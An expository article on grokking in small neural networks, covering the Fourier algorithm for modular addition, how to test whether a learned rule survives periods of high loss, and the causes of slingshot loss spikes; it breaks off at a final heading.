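# Whether a grokked solution survives periods of high loss, and how to test for it

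## Grokking and the rule a network learns

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early, but starts to answer new examples correctly only after much more training on the same data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect, in small networks trained on arithmetic tables. Such tables have since become a common testbed for theories of generalisation, partly because the networks are small enough for researchers to work out what the weights compute.

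### How such a network learns, and how researchers score it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs on a set of examples. To test whether the network has learned anything beyond those examples, the researcher randomly splits all the available examples into a training set and a held-out set before training starts. The held-out set, which many papers call the "test" or "validation" set, is used only to measure performance, never to change the weights. The researcher also saves copies of the weights at chosen steps, called checkpoints, to examine the network later or restart training from that point. A faithful restart also requires the optimiser's internal state.

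For each possible answer c, the last layer of the network (the readout) produces a number z_c, the logit of that answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

probability of c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), with the sum running over all answers j.

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the right answer has the largest logit. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over examples. One often changes without the other. With 113 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. A network that gives each right answer a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of about 9.2, although its accuracy may be no worse. A network with perfect accuracy can still lower its loss by making all its logits larger, which usually means larger weights.

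The rule for changing the weights is the optimiser. Plain gradient descent computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight downhill in proportion to it. Most grokking experiments use a variant that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
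v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by −α·m/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Both averages start at zero, so Adam also applies a correction that matters mainly in the earliest steps.) If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, m and √v shrink by the same factor, so the step stays the same size as long as √v is well above ε. Adam can therefore still take sizeable steps when almost no training loss is left. This matters for slingshots, which are repeating cycles in which the last layer's weights grow, the loss spikes, and the network recovers.

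Weight decay counteracts the pressure towards large logits by shrinking each weight by a small fraction at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that common software implemented what it called weight decay by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then rescaled the penalty along with the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrank too little. Their version, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately and at the same rate to every weight.

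### The first report and the standard test case

Power and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol. The network could not see that 5 comes after 4, and had to infer everything from which symbols occurred together. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, and half the table was used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and came near perfect only towards step 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell.

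They chose that run, which used Adam without weight decay, for emphasis, and in most of their experiments the network generalised much sooner. Weight decay was the most helpful change they tried, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. The network took longer to generalise when it had less training data. On one of their tasks, when training data made up 25 to 30% of the table, each further percentage point they removed added 40 to 50% to the median time to generalise.

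The standard test case today is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and held out the other 8,940 or so. They ran AdamW for 40,000 epochs, where each epoch was one pass through the training set and, in this set-up, one training step. The network fitted the training pairs quickly, but held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

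Their weight decay was strong. With their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the usual PyTorch implementation multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight halves in about 700 steps if gradient updates don't restore it. A network trained this way eventually loses structure that no longer helps it fit the training data.

Whether a network groks, and how long it takes, depends a good deal on the settings and even on the random seed. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five two-layer networks, identical except for their seed, on addition modulo 97. Four grokked, with delays from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked after 400,000. They also trained a deeper network, which grokked quickly on all three seeds they tried with a weight decay of 0.001. When they doubled the weight decay, the network did not fit even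 the training set within the 60,000 steps they allowed.

The role of weight decay depends on the set-up too. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) obtained grokking with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularisation. So weight decay speeds up grokking and in some set-ups makes it possible, but it is not a defining feature of grokking.

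### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues then worked out that their trained network adds numbers by placing them on a circle and adding their angles. Let w_k = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is the whole number of times the input goes round the circle as it runs from 0 to p. The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding, the first layer, turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), for a handful of frequencies k.
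2. The middle layers multiply these and combine the products by the school identities for the sum of two angles. With A for the angle w_k a and B for the angle w_k b, cos(A+B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A+B) = cos A sin B + sin A cos B. Since A+B is w_k(a+b), the network now has the cosine and sine of the angle that belongs to the sum.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights form cos(w_k(a+b))cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))sin(w_k c), which equals cos(w_k(a+b−c)).
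4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the chosen frequencies, each with some weight. In full, each term is cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). All of them reach their maximum of 1 together when c is the right answer, and elsewhere they tend to cancel.

A small case makes this concrete. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1 the number 3 sits at an angle of about 154 degrees and 5 at about 257. The angles add up to 411 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51, and 51 degrees is where the number 1 sits. The scores for the seven candidate answers, with equal weights on the frequencies, are these:

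| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer has the highest logit, 1, but its neighbours on the circle are close at 0.62. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 2 against 0.40. Accuracy on this example is perfect either way, but the loss differs because softmax gives the right answer a probability of 0.31 with frequency 1 alone (a loss of 1.18) and 0.59 with both frequencies (a loss of 0.53). Multiplying all the logits by ten lowers these losses to about 0.05 and 0.0000002 without changing the rule.

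With p = 113, the runner-up scores much closer to the correct answer. It would score 0.998 against 1 whichever single frequency the network used, so the network needs several. Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on five key frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Stronger evidence came from deleting frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, from an already tiny 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

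The rule is spread across many neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 responded mostly to one frequency each, and 44 of those shared frequency 14. Gromov wrote down exact cosine weights for a simpler two-layer network and showed why having many neurons helps. Each neuron produces the wanted term in a+b along with unwanted ones, such as a term in a−b. Across many neurons with differently shifted waves, the wanted terms add up and the unwanted ones average out. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation as a majority vote. It also explains that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one comes to dominate depends on the random starting weights. Two networks that have learned addition equally well can therefore use different key frequencies.

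They may also differ in the algorithm they use. Networks built much like Nanda and colleagues' often learn a variant that *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the Pizza algorithm, as distinct from the Clock algorithm described above, and some contain several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a rough class and the groups together identify it. Studies of these networks commonly find periodic structure, but it is cleaner in some networks than in others. In Manir and Rupa's networks, the top five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's Fourier energy in a transformer but only about 75% in simpler networks. Anyone looking for the rule in a given network therefore has to establish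 first which version it learned.

### Two solutions in one network

The Fourier algorithm is a generalising solution, meaning that its weights compute the sum for any pair, including pairs outside the training set. A memorising solution fits the training pairs without implementing the rule, so it can get all 3,830 of them right and still fail on the other 8,940.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between a generalising solution and a memorising one. In their simplified model, the logits are w_G times the generalising solution's output plus w_M times the memorising solution's output. Memorising is quicker to learn, so w_M grows first. The generalising solution is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits from smaller weights, so training with weight decay gradually shifts strength towards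 it. Grokking in their simulation required both the difference in speed and the difference in efficiency. When they made the generalising solution less efficient, held-out loss never fell. When they let both solutions learn at the same speed, held-out loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. The simulation used fixed lookup tables in place of learned mechanisms, so it shows that these differences can produce grokking, but not that they explain every real case.

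A network can contain both the memorising solution and the general one for thousands of epochs. Nanda and colleagues tracked their main network with two measures built on the key frequencies, restricted loss and excluded loss, and found that it memorised during roughly the first 1,400 epochs. The Fourier algorithm formed between then and epoch 9,400, but training and held-out loss stayed flat, so neither showed the change. Held-out loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised part. Varma and colleagues also produced lasting mixtures. With a training set near the size at which the two solutions are equally efficient, one network settled at a held-out accuracy of 83%. When they continued training a grokked network on a much smaller set of examples, it returned to memorising and its held-out accuracy collapsed.

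A rising loss does not by itself show whether a grokked network has lost its generalising solution. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, held-out loss climbed until about step 100,000, before the network generalised, and in Gromov's experiments it peaked right before grokking. Training loss can also rise for benign reasons. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network to tell whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. Its training loss went up slightly just before it generalised, because weight decay was making the weights smaller and the fit slightly worse. But they also found a small modular-addition network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then went back to memorising. Its embeddings were still periodic, so part of the machinery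 was evidently still there even though the network no longer generalised.

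## What survival means, and why the loss cannot show it

Pearce and colleagues' network went back to memorising but kept its periodic embeddings. Whether the rule survived depends on what counts as survival. A learned rule can persist in the weights, features or outputs, or as an ability to recover quickly. It can persist in one of these ways but not another.

### Weights, features, outputs and recovery

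The weights hold the rule if they would compute it from properly encoded inputs. The features are the numbers that reach the readout for a given pair. They hold the rule if a simple readout can turn them into right answers for pairs outside the training set. The outputs hold the rule if the network's own answers are right. The network's ability to recover is greater the fewer further training steps it needs before its answers are right again.

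Weights can move a long way without changing the answers. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes such a drift in language models. If training adds the same vector to every row of the readout, every logit for a given input shifts by the same amount s. Softmax cancels the shift, because exp(z_c + s)/Σ_j exp(z_j + s) equals exp(z_c)/Σ_j exp(z_j). (This holds in exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues argue that large shifts cause rounding errors on real hardware.) So how far the weights have moved is a poor measure of damage. A small change in the wrong place could also do a lot of harm. If a spike scrambled only the embedding, the middle layers would still have the weights for combining sines and cosines, but would no longer receive any.

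A network's features can support accurate answers before its outputs are accurate, and they can get worse while its outputs improve on the training data. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At intervals they fitted a separate readout to the features, using only the training pairs, and never put it into the network. This refit reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own readouts reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, re-examined a set-up in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from only 1,000 images and starts with greatly enlarged weights. The accuracy of a refit fell while the network was fitting its training images, so the features were getting worse as the training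 score improved. The features did not deteriorate in this way with ordinary starting weights and the full training set.

Earlier training can speed up relearning even when the model's outputs show no trace of it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and switched them abruptly to another. In the German-to-French case, they tested how much German remained by connecting the model's current audio layers to its original German output layers. After 4,000 updates on French, the combination predicted 25.9% of word fragments correctly, against 25.4% when the audio was shuffled, so the German seemed to be gone. But when training on German resumed much later, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only learned French.

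### Four outcomes of a high-loss period

For a network that has already grokked, a period of high loss can end in four ways.

- **Retained but not expressed.** The weights and features still compute the rule for unseen pairs, but something downstream, such as a distorted readout, keeps it out of the answers.
- **Partly damaged.** Some of the machinery still works and some does not. A network with five key frequencies might keep three.
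- **Lost and relearned.** Nothing remains beyond what a network without the rule would show, and later training builds the solution again. If training never rebuilds it, the rule is simply lost.
- **Replaced by a different general solution.** The network generalises afterwards, but with other frequencies or another algorithm.

Each outcome would produce a different pattern across four kinds of evidence. In the table, "control" means a comparable network that never learned the rule, and "noise baseline" means the value a measurement gives for networks or data that lack the structure being tested for.

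| Outcome | Algorithm measured directly during the period | Refit of the readout during the period | Recovery time | Frequencies before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained but not expressed | Close to its earlier value | High held-out accuracy | Usually much shorter than the control's | The same, at similar strengths |
| Partly damaged | Lower, but above the noise baseline | Between the earlier value and the control's | Usually shorter than the control's | Largely the same, some weaker or missing |
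| Lost and relearned | At the noise baseline | No better than the control's | About as long as the control's | Free to differ |
| Replaced | The old solution fades while another grows | High if the two overlap in time, low if there is a gap | Uninformative alone | A different set or a different spread |

The last column is hard to use because a list of frequencies can stay the same even if the solution changes. In He and colleagues' wide two-layer networks, the 512 neurons together covered every available frequency, so the lists from before and after would match regardless. The strength of each frequency is more informative. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks that solve addition modulo 31 by keeping or removing their leading frequencies and comparing the effect with that of 20 random choices of frequencies. Both networks relied on their leading frequencies, but one spread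 its dependence over more of them.

A replacement solution may also have a form that the researcher's measure wasn't built to detect. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single-neuron network doesn't have to produce a neuron devoted to one frequency. If a measure that assumes single-frequency neurons falls to its noise baseline, the old solution is probably gone, but a new one could already be in place.

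### What a loss value leaves open

A network that guesses uniformly among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73 and an accuracy below 1%. Another network can have a higher loss even though it is right on 95% of examples. Suppose its loss on those examples is almost zero, but on the other 5% the right answer's logit is 100 below the top one. Each wrong example then has a loss of about 100, so the mean loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If every logit shrinks to a tenth of its size, the loss on each wrong example falls to about 10 and the mean loss falls to roughly 0.5 (provided the right answer led by a similar margin on the other 95%), while the accuracy stays at 95%.

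The reverse case is a network that is always right, but only by a tiny margin. If the correct logit exceeds 112 equal wrong logits by δ, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−δ)). At δ = 0.01 the loss is 4.717, almost the same as for uniform guessing, even though accuracy is 100%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that training can pass through such states. From specially constructed starting weights, their network kept every training pair correct and its training loss within 0.0201 of ln p while held-out accuracy went from zero to one.

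Accuracy can also fail to show whether the rule has survived. In the earlier example with p = 7 and two frequencies, the right answer always scored 2.00 and no rival scored more than 0.40. Suppose a disturbance adds 5 to the logit of answer 4 for every input. The network then answers 4 to everything, so its accuracy drops to one in seven. Its mean loss rises from 0.53 to 2.39, which is worse than the 1.95 from uniform guessing. Yet the Fourier computation is intact, and subtracting 5 from that one logit restores every answer. Accuracy can also hide real damage. If a network with p = 113 loses all but one of its frequencies, leaving a single cosine of weight 1, its loss is 3.96, but in exact arithmetic it still gets every answer right.

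Real training runs show the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues suppressed visible loss spikes in their language models by excluding as little as 0.2% of tokens, those with the highest loss, from training. This is consistent with the spikes coming from a few examples with enormous losses, although excluding tokens also changed what the models learned from and slowed learning overall. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied slingshots, in which one update, typically about 50 times larger than in the previous epoch, returns the loss to the level of random guessing. In their modular-division runs, held-out accuracy rose a step with each spike. An earlier study of a simpler task, *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022), found that spikes in training loss coincided with changes in the structure of the features, which could help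 or harm generalisation.

A slow rise in training loss also gives no clear sign of whether a network will keep fitting its training data. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a one-block transformer whose logits were all multiplied by a single number that shrank gradually from 2 towards 1. Training loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy was rising, and they logged no training errors. When they held the multiplier fixed, the loss fell instead. In a two-block version, training loss also rose as the network generalised, but training errors appeared 1,400 to 5,700 updates after held-out accuracy first reached 99%. Held-out accuracy then fell, and 6 of the 10 runs ended below 99%.

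A training loss that stays low does not guarantee survival either. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports a digit-recognition network whose held-out accuracy fell substantially long after grokking, while its training accuracy remained essentially perfect. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a similar collapse in modular addition as "catastrophic forgetting", based on a statistic computed from the weight matrices. This may be right, but the statistic does not identify which frequencies remain, so it cannot distinguish a lost solution from a damaged one.

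### Why "it recovered" is weak evidence

A network that grokked once can usually grok again, because it still has the training set, optimiser and capacity that were sufficient the first time. Recovery after a spike is therefore expected whether or not the rule survived. Retention is a property of the network at one checkpoint, while recoverability also depends on the training that follows, including the data, the learning rate and the number of steps allowed.

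How quickly a model recovers is better evidence of survival than the fact that it recovers, but only when there is a comparison. Plantinga and colleagues needed two comparisons, because their German-to-French models might have relearned German faster simply from having already trained on two languages. They therefore also trained English-to-French models, and the German-to-French models still needed 12.8% fewer steps to learn German. They then exchanged layers between models, and the advantage shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers. Apparently, the models had kept a set of low-level sound features but lost much of the rest of their German, which counts as severe partial damage among the four outcomes.

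Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled the history even more tightly, using invented facts in a small language model. One version of the model learned a fact, another saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three then trained on thousands of other facts. When the first version had partly forgotten the fact, it relearned it with about 0.7 fewer updates than the second needed to learn it, a saving of about 18% on the roughly four updates a new fact required. The third version had no advantage over the second. The effect is small and could not have been detected without the matched versions. Zhou also notes that it doesn't show where in the network anything is stored.

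In one of Zhou's discarded experiments, harsher training made the learned and unlearned versions equally bad at the facts, but only because it wrecked the model completely. If the two had then relearned at the same speed, that would have been little evidence of whether the facts had been retained beforehand.

A network can keep the rule and still recover slowly. In the p = 7 network with 5 added to one logit, all the answers become right again once the offset falls below 1.6. If weight decay alone shrank the offset, at Nanda and colleagues' rate of 0.1% per step, that would take about 1,140 steps, with the rule intact throughout. The gradient would probably remove the offset sooner, but how soon depends on the optimiser. A refitted readout could correct the error immediately, which is why the table needs both tests.

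### Whether an unexpressed solution counts

A serious objection to latent retention is that a solution must produce right answers, so a network that gets everything wrong has none, whatever patterns an analyst finds inside it. The objection has force because the inputs a and b determine the sum, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could get the right answer from a completely untrained network by doing the addition itself. In one of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's constructions, the features were rich enough before the first update for some readout to compute any function of the two inputs. Yet the refit, which had only the training pairs to learn from, scored zero on held-out pairs.

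To claim retention is to predict what will happen under a stated intervention. For example, one might predict that a linear readout, fitted to frozen features on the training pairs alone, will answer held-out pairs far better than it does for a control. Such a claim can be false, and for an untrained network it normally would be. Psychologists reason about memory in much the same way. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) reviews experiments in which an animal stops showing a learned response, then reacquires it faster than it first learned it or shows it again spontaneously, so the memory had persisted while the response was absent.

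The drawback of this reply is that retention is always relative to the intervention. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-block transformer, the ordinary refit reached 50% held-out accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network's own readout. When restricted to the eight frequencies strongest on the training data, the same refit reached it a median of 700 updates before the readout. The network's own logits, restricted to those frequencies, led by about as much, so the restriction evidently worked by removing memorised terms that were masking the rule. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary refit would have concluded that the features lagged behind the outputs. A claim of retention therefore has to specify which parts of the network stay frozen, what the researcher changes, which data the change may use, and what the same procedure yields on a network that never learned the rule.

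## Identifying and recording the high-loss period

Anyone who claims that a network retained its solution also has to specify which period of high loss they mean. Loss can rise for very different reasons, and sometimes it rises before the network has learned a rule it could lose.

### Reading the curves

Training loss, held-out loss and the two accuracies are enough for a first diagnosis.

| What the curves do | Kind of period | What it means for survival |
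|---|---|---|
| Training loss is near zero, held-out loss is high or climbing, and held-out accuracy has never been high | Before grokking | The network has no finished rule to lose |
| Training loss jumps within a few steps, then falls back | Loss spike | The rule may be intact, damaged or rebuilt |
| Training loss rises over thousands of steps while both accuracies stay near 100% | Slow rise | The logits may simply be getting smaller |
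| Held-out accuracy falls after grokking while training loss stays near zero | Late collapse | Generalisation has failed, but part of the rule may remain |

A late collapse and the period before grokking can look identical in a short stretch of the log. For example, around step 100,000 of Power and colleagues' best-known run, training accuracy was near perfect and held-out loss was high, as in a late collapse. The earlier log distinguishes the two because it shows whether held-out accuracy had ever been high.

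When the loss rises slowly, a quick check is to multiply all the logits by the single constant that minimises the training loss, then recompute the training and test losses. If both return to about their earlier values, the logits have shrunk but their pattern has hardly changed.

Spikes are easiest to see on a logarithmic scale. Training loss can grow ten-thousandfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, and the network may still give every right answer a probability of 0.999. A workable convention is to define a spike as training loss above ten times its median over the previous 1,000 steps, and to record separately whether training accuracy fell. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so it's best to choose it before looking at the results.

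### The slingshot cycle

The spikes that researchers have studied most closely in grokking networks are slingshots, which Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) named and described in *The Slingshot Mechanism*. Their main example was a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights, which they trained on modular division with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and without weight decay. Once the network had fitted its training examples, it went through the same cycle again and again:

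1. The norm of the readout's weights, meaning their overall size, grows quickly. Training loss stays low and the features barely change.
2. Training loss spikes and the network gets some training examples wrong. The features change abruptly.
3. The norm levels off while training loss fluctuates. Later the norm starts growing again.

Thilak and colleagues found the cycle in several other kinds of network, including convolutional networks trained on 200 photographs and networks with only linear layers. It appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. It did not appear with plain stochastic gradient descent, or with Adagrad, which adds up all past squared gradients without discounting older ones. Adagrad's steps therefore can't grow when gradients shrink, whereas Adam's can grow relative to the gradient.

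They suspected that the norm grows until the loss surface is too sharply curved for Adam, which then abruptly moves the weights elsewhere. In support of this, they found that the curvature along the direction of Adam's step peaked whenever the norm stopped growing, and that the cycles became rarer as they raised Adam's constant ε, with none at ε = 10⁻⁵. But they said they had no satisfactory theory of the mechanism.

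### How rounding can start a slingshot

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a different cause, the way computers store numbers. The usual format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. Adding a number much smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 therefore gives exactly 1.

This matters for cross-entropy because the software computes ln Σ_j exp(z_j) by first taking out the largest logit, z_m:

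ln Σ_j exp(z_j) = z_m + ln Σ_j exp(z_j − z_m)

The sum on the right is 1, from the top answer, plus the contributions of all the others. Once the top answer leads by more than 23 ln 2 (about 16), the sum rounds to 1. The software then gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0.

If there are only two possible answers and the right one's logit leads by 17, the wrong answer's probability is e⁻¹⁷, about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. In exact arithmetic the gradient is −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ for the right logit and +4.1 × 10⁻⁸ for the wrong one, so the two add up to zero. In float32 the right logit's gradient becomes 0, because 1 + 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1. The wrong logit's gradient stays at +4.1 × 10⁻⁸, which float32 can store on its own, so the two no longer cancel.

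The readout has one row of weights for each of the K possible answers. Let w be the average of those rows, h the average feature vector over the examples, and r the total probability left on wrong answers. In exact arithmetic the gradients cancel, so training never moves w. With the rounding error, and with plain gradient descent at learning rate α, Liu and colleagues derive:

w ← w − (αr/K)·h
h ← h − αr·w

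Each vector pushes the other in the opposite direction until w = −h/√K, and from then on both grow by a factor of 1 + αr/√K at every step. This growth is exponential, and its speed depends on the optimiser. With α = 0.001, r = 10⁻⁷ and K = 97, the factor exceeds 1 by only about 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible. But when gradients are tiny, Adam's effective learning rate approaches α/ε, which is 100,000 at the default ε of 10⁻⁸. The same formula then gives growth of about 0.1% per step, so both vectors double roughly every 700 steps.

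At first this growth is harmless because it adds the same large negative number to every logit for a given example, and softmax cancels it. But examples that the network classifies less confidently have a larger r, so their features move faster. Eventually the right answer's lead drops below 16 for some of them, and the missing gradient returns all at once.

By then Adam's running average of squared gradients has become very small. Liu and colleagues estimate the next step for a single weight with α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, when the gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷:

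m = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸
√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸
step = 0.001 × m/(√v + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

That matches what they measured. Typical updates in the readout were about 10⁻⁵ before the spike and clustered around ±4 × 10⁻⁴ at the spike. The estimate fits the updates at the spike better than those before it, since a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would already have produced steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. Most weights must have had smaller gradients than that, or gradients that kept changing sign. This is consistent with the explanation, because a gradient that starts at 10⁻¹⁰ takes Adam's step from 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, close to the measured jump.

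### How good the evidence for rounding is

The most direct test was to change the numerical precision. Slingshots disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained in float64. They also disappeared when only the loss calculation used float64 and the weights stayed in float32, which locates the problem in the loss calculation.

In a second intervention, Liu and colleagues left the rounding in place but subtracted the average gradient across all the logits for each example, so that the gradients added up to zero again. This stopped the slingshots. The subtraction would do nothing in exact arithmetic, where the average is already zero, so the imbalance was very likely necessary for the spikes.

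They also tested the role of Adam by switching to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 as soon as training loss reached exactly zero. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered. So a very large effective learning rate is enough to cause the spike, while recovery seems to depend on Adam's ability to shorten its steps afterwards.

Raising ε is a weaker test. Liu and colleagues found fewer spikes at 10⁻⁶ and none at 10⁻⁵, much as Thilak and colleagues had. But a larger ε limits how far Adam can magnify a small gradient, so it would also suppress spikes caused by curvature. It can even stop learning, as Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. In Thilak and colleagues' run with ε = 10⁻⁵, the network had still not generalised after 500,000 updates. Spikes may therefore vanish at a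 larger ε because the network has stopped changing.

Prieto and colleagues had studied the same rounding error a year earlier under the name Softmax Collapse. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and measured, at every epoch, the share of training examples for which rounding erased the wrong answers' contribution to the softmax. Generalisation stopped when the collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. In another run, they took a network that would otherwise have generalised and set the right answers' gradients to zero from epoch 6,000, and it stopped improving. They conjectured that slingshots help because the large update moves the network out of the collapse. They left open whether the collapse causes the slingshots, but Liu and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that it does. Both ideas can be true, since rounding could set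 off the spike and the spike could then restore the missing gradients.

Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes that training can move the features freely, which is less realistic in shallow networks. Not every rounding error leads to a spike, either. One of their seven combinations of network and task, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, never produced a slingshot, which they attribute to r shrinking too quickly for the feedback to build up. In a language model, about 4,000 of the roughly 131,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero without causing a visible spike, and computing the loss in float64 made the logits grow more. The evidence is strongest for small classifiers trained without weight decay on all their data or large batches of it, as in many grokking experiments.

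### Spikes with other causes

Adam can also become unstable without any rounding error. Picture a valley in which the slope increases by λ for every unit of distance from the bottom. Plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − αλ at each step, so if αλ is greater than 2, every step overshoots to a point further up the other side. For Adam, the comparison is between its effective learning rate and a critical one:

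effective rate = α/(√v + ε)
critical rate = 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)λ)

With β₁ = 0.9, the critical rate is 38/λ. While training is stable, √v shrinks, so the effective rate rises until it passes the critical rate. The loss then rises sharply, the large gradients restore v, and training stabilizes until the cycle repeats. On a loss curve, this could look much like a slingshot.

*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (Tang, Chen and Liu, 2026) mapped where such spikes occur by varying β₁ and β₂ in six set-ups, including one-layer transformers that learned addition and division modulo 53. In every set-up, the boundary between spiky and calm training was close to a straight line, 1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁), with spikes at larger values of β₂. The fit for modular division puts the boundary at β₂ ≈ 0.73 when β₁ is 0.9, so common β₂ settings such as 0.98 and 0.999 are well inside the spiky region.

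Liu and colleagues argue that curvature can't explain late spikes, because the curvature of cross-entropy loss falls to zero as a network becomes certain of its training answers. Tang and colleagues agree that this happens at the bottom of the valley, but they found that the flat part can be extremely narrow. Shortly before a spike in their modular-division network, it was around 10⁻⁶ wide in the direction of Adam's step, with steep walls on either side. A typical step was 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, enough to land on a wall. The curvature argument therefore doesn't rule out an unstable optimiser, and the float64 test is better evidence than that argument. Tang and colleagues also treat rounding as a separate cause of spikes.

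Both kinds of spike can occur in a single run. Liu and colleagues trained a network with only 20 hidden units, and its loss spiked both early and late in training. When they repeated the run in float64, the late spikes disappeared but the early ones remained. A researcher therefore needs to diagnose each spike separately.

Weight decay can cause spikes too, in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals that pass through them to a standard size. Doubling or halving the weights just before such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so weight decay can keep shrinking them at no cost to the fit. But each time those weights halve, the curvature of the loss with respect to them quadruples. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derived the norm below which a spike should occur:

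critical norm = √(αρ/2), where ρ = (current norm)² × (curvature along the gradient)

In their experiments, spikes coincided with periods when a layer's weights stayed below this value. In digit-recognition networks they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, stronger weight decay caused spikes when the networks used normalisation, but not in otherwise similar networks without it. In a transformer with 187 million weights, spikes became less frequent when Li and colleagues switched off weight decay in the feed-forward blocks. They also list unusual batches of data as a known cause of spikes, but this cause can't apply when every step uses the whole training set.

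### Telling the causes apart

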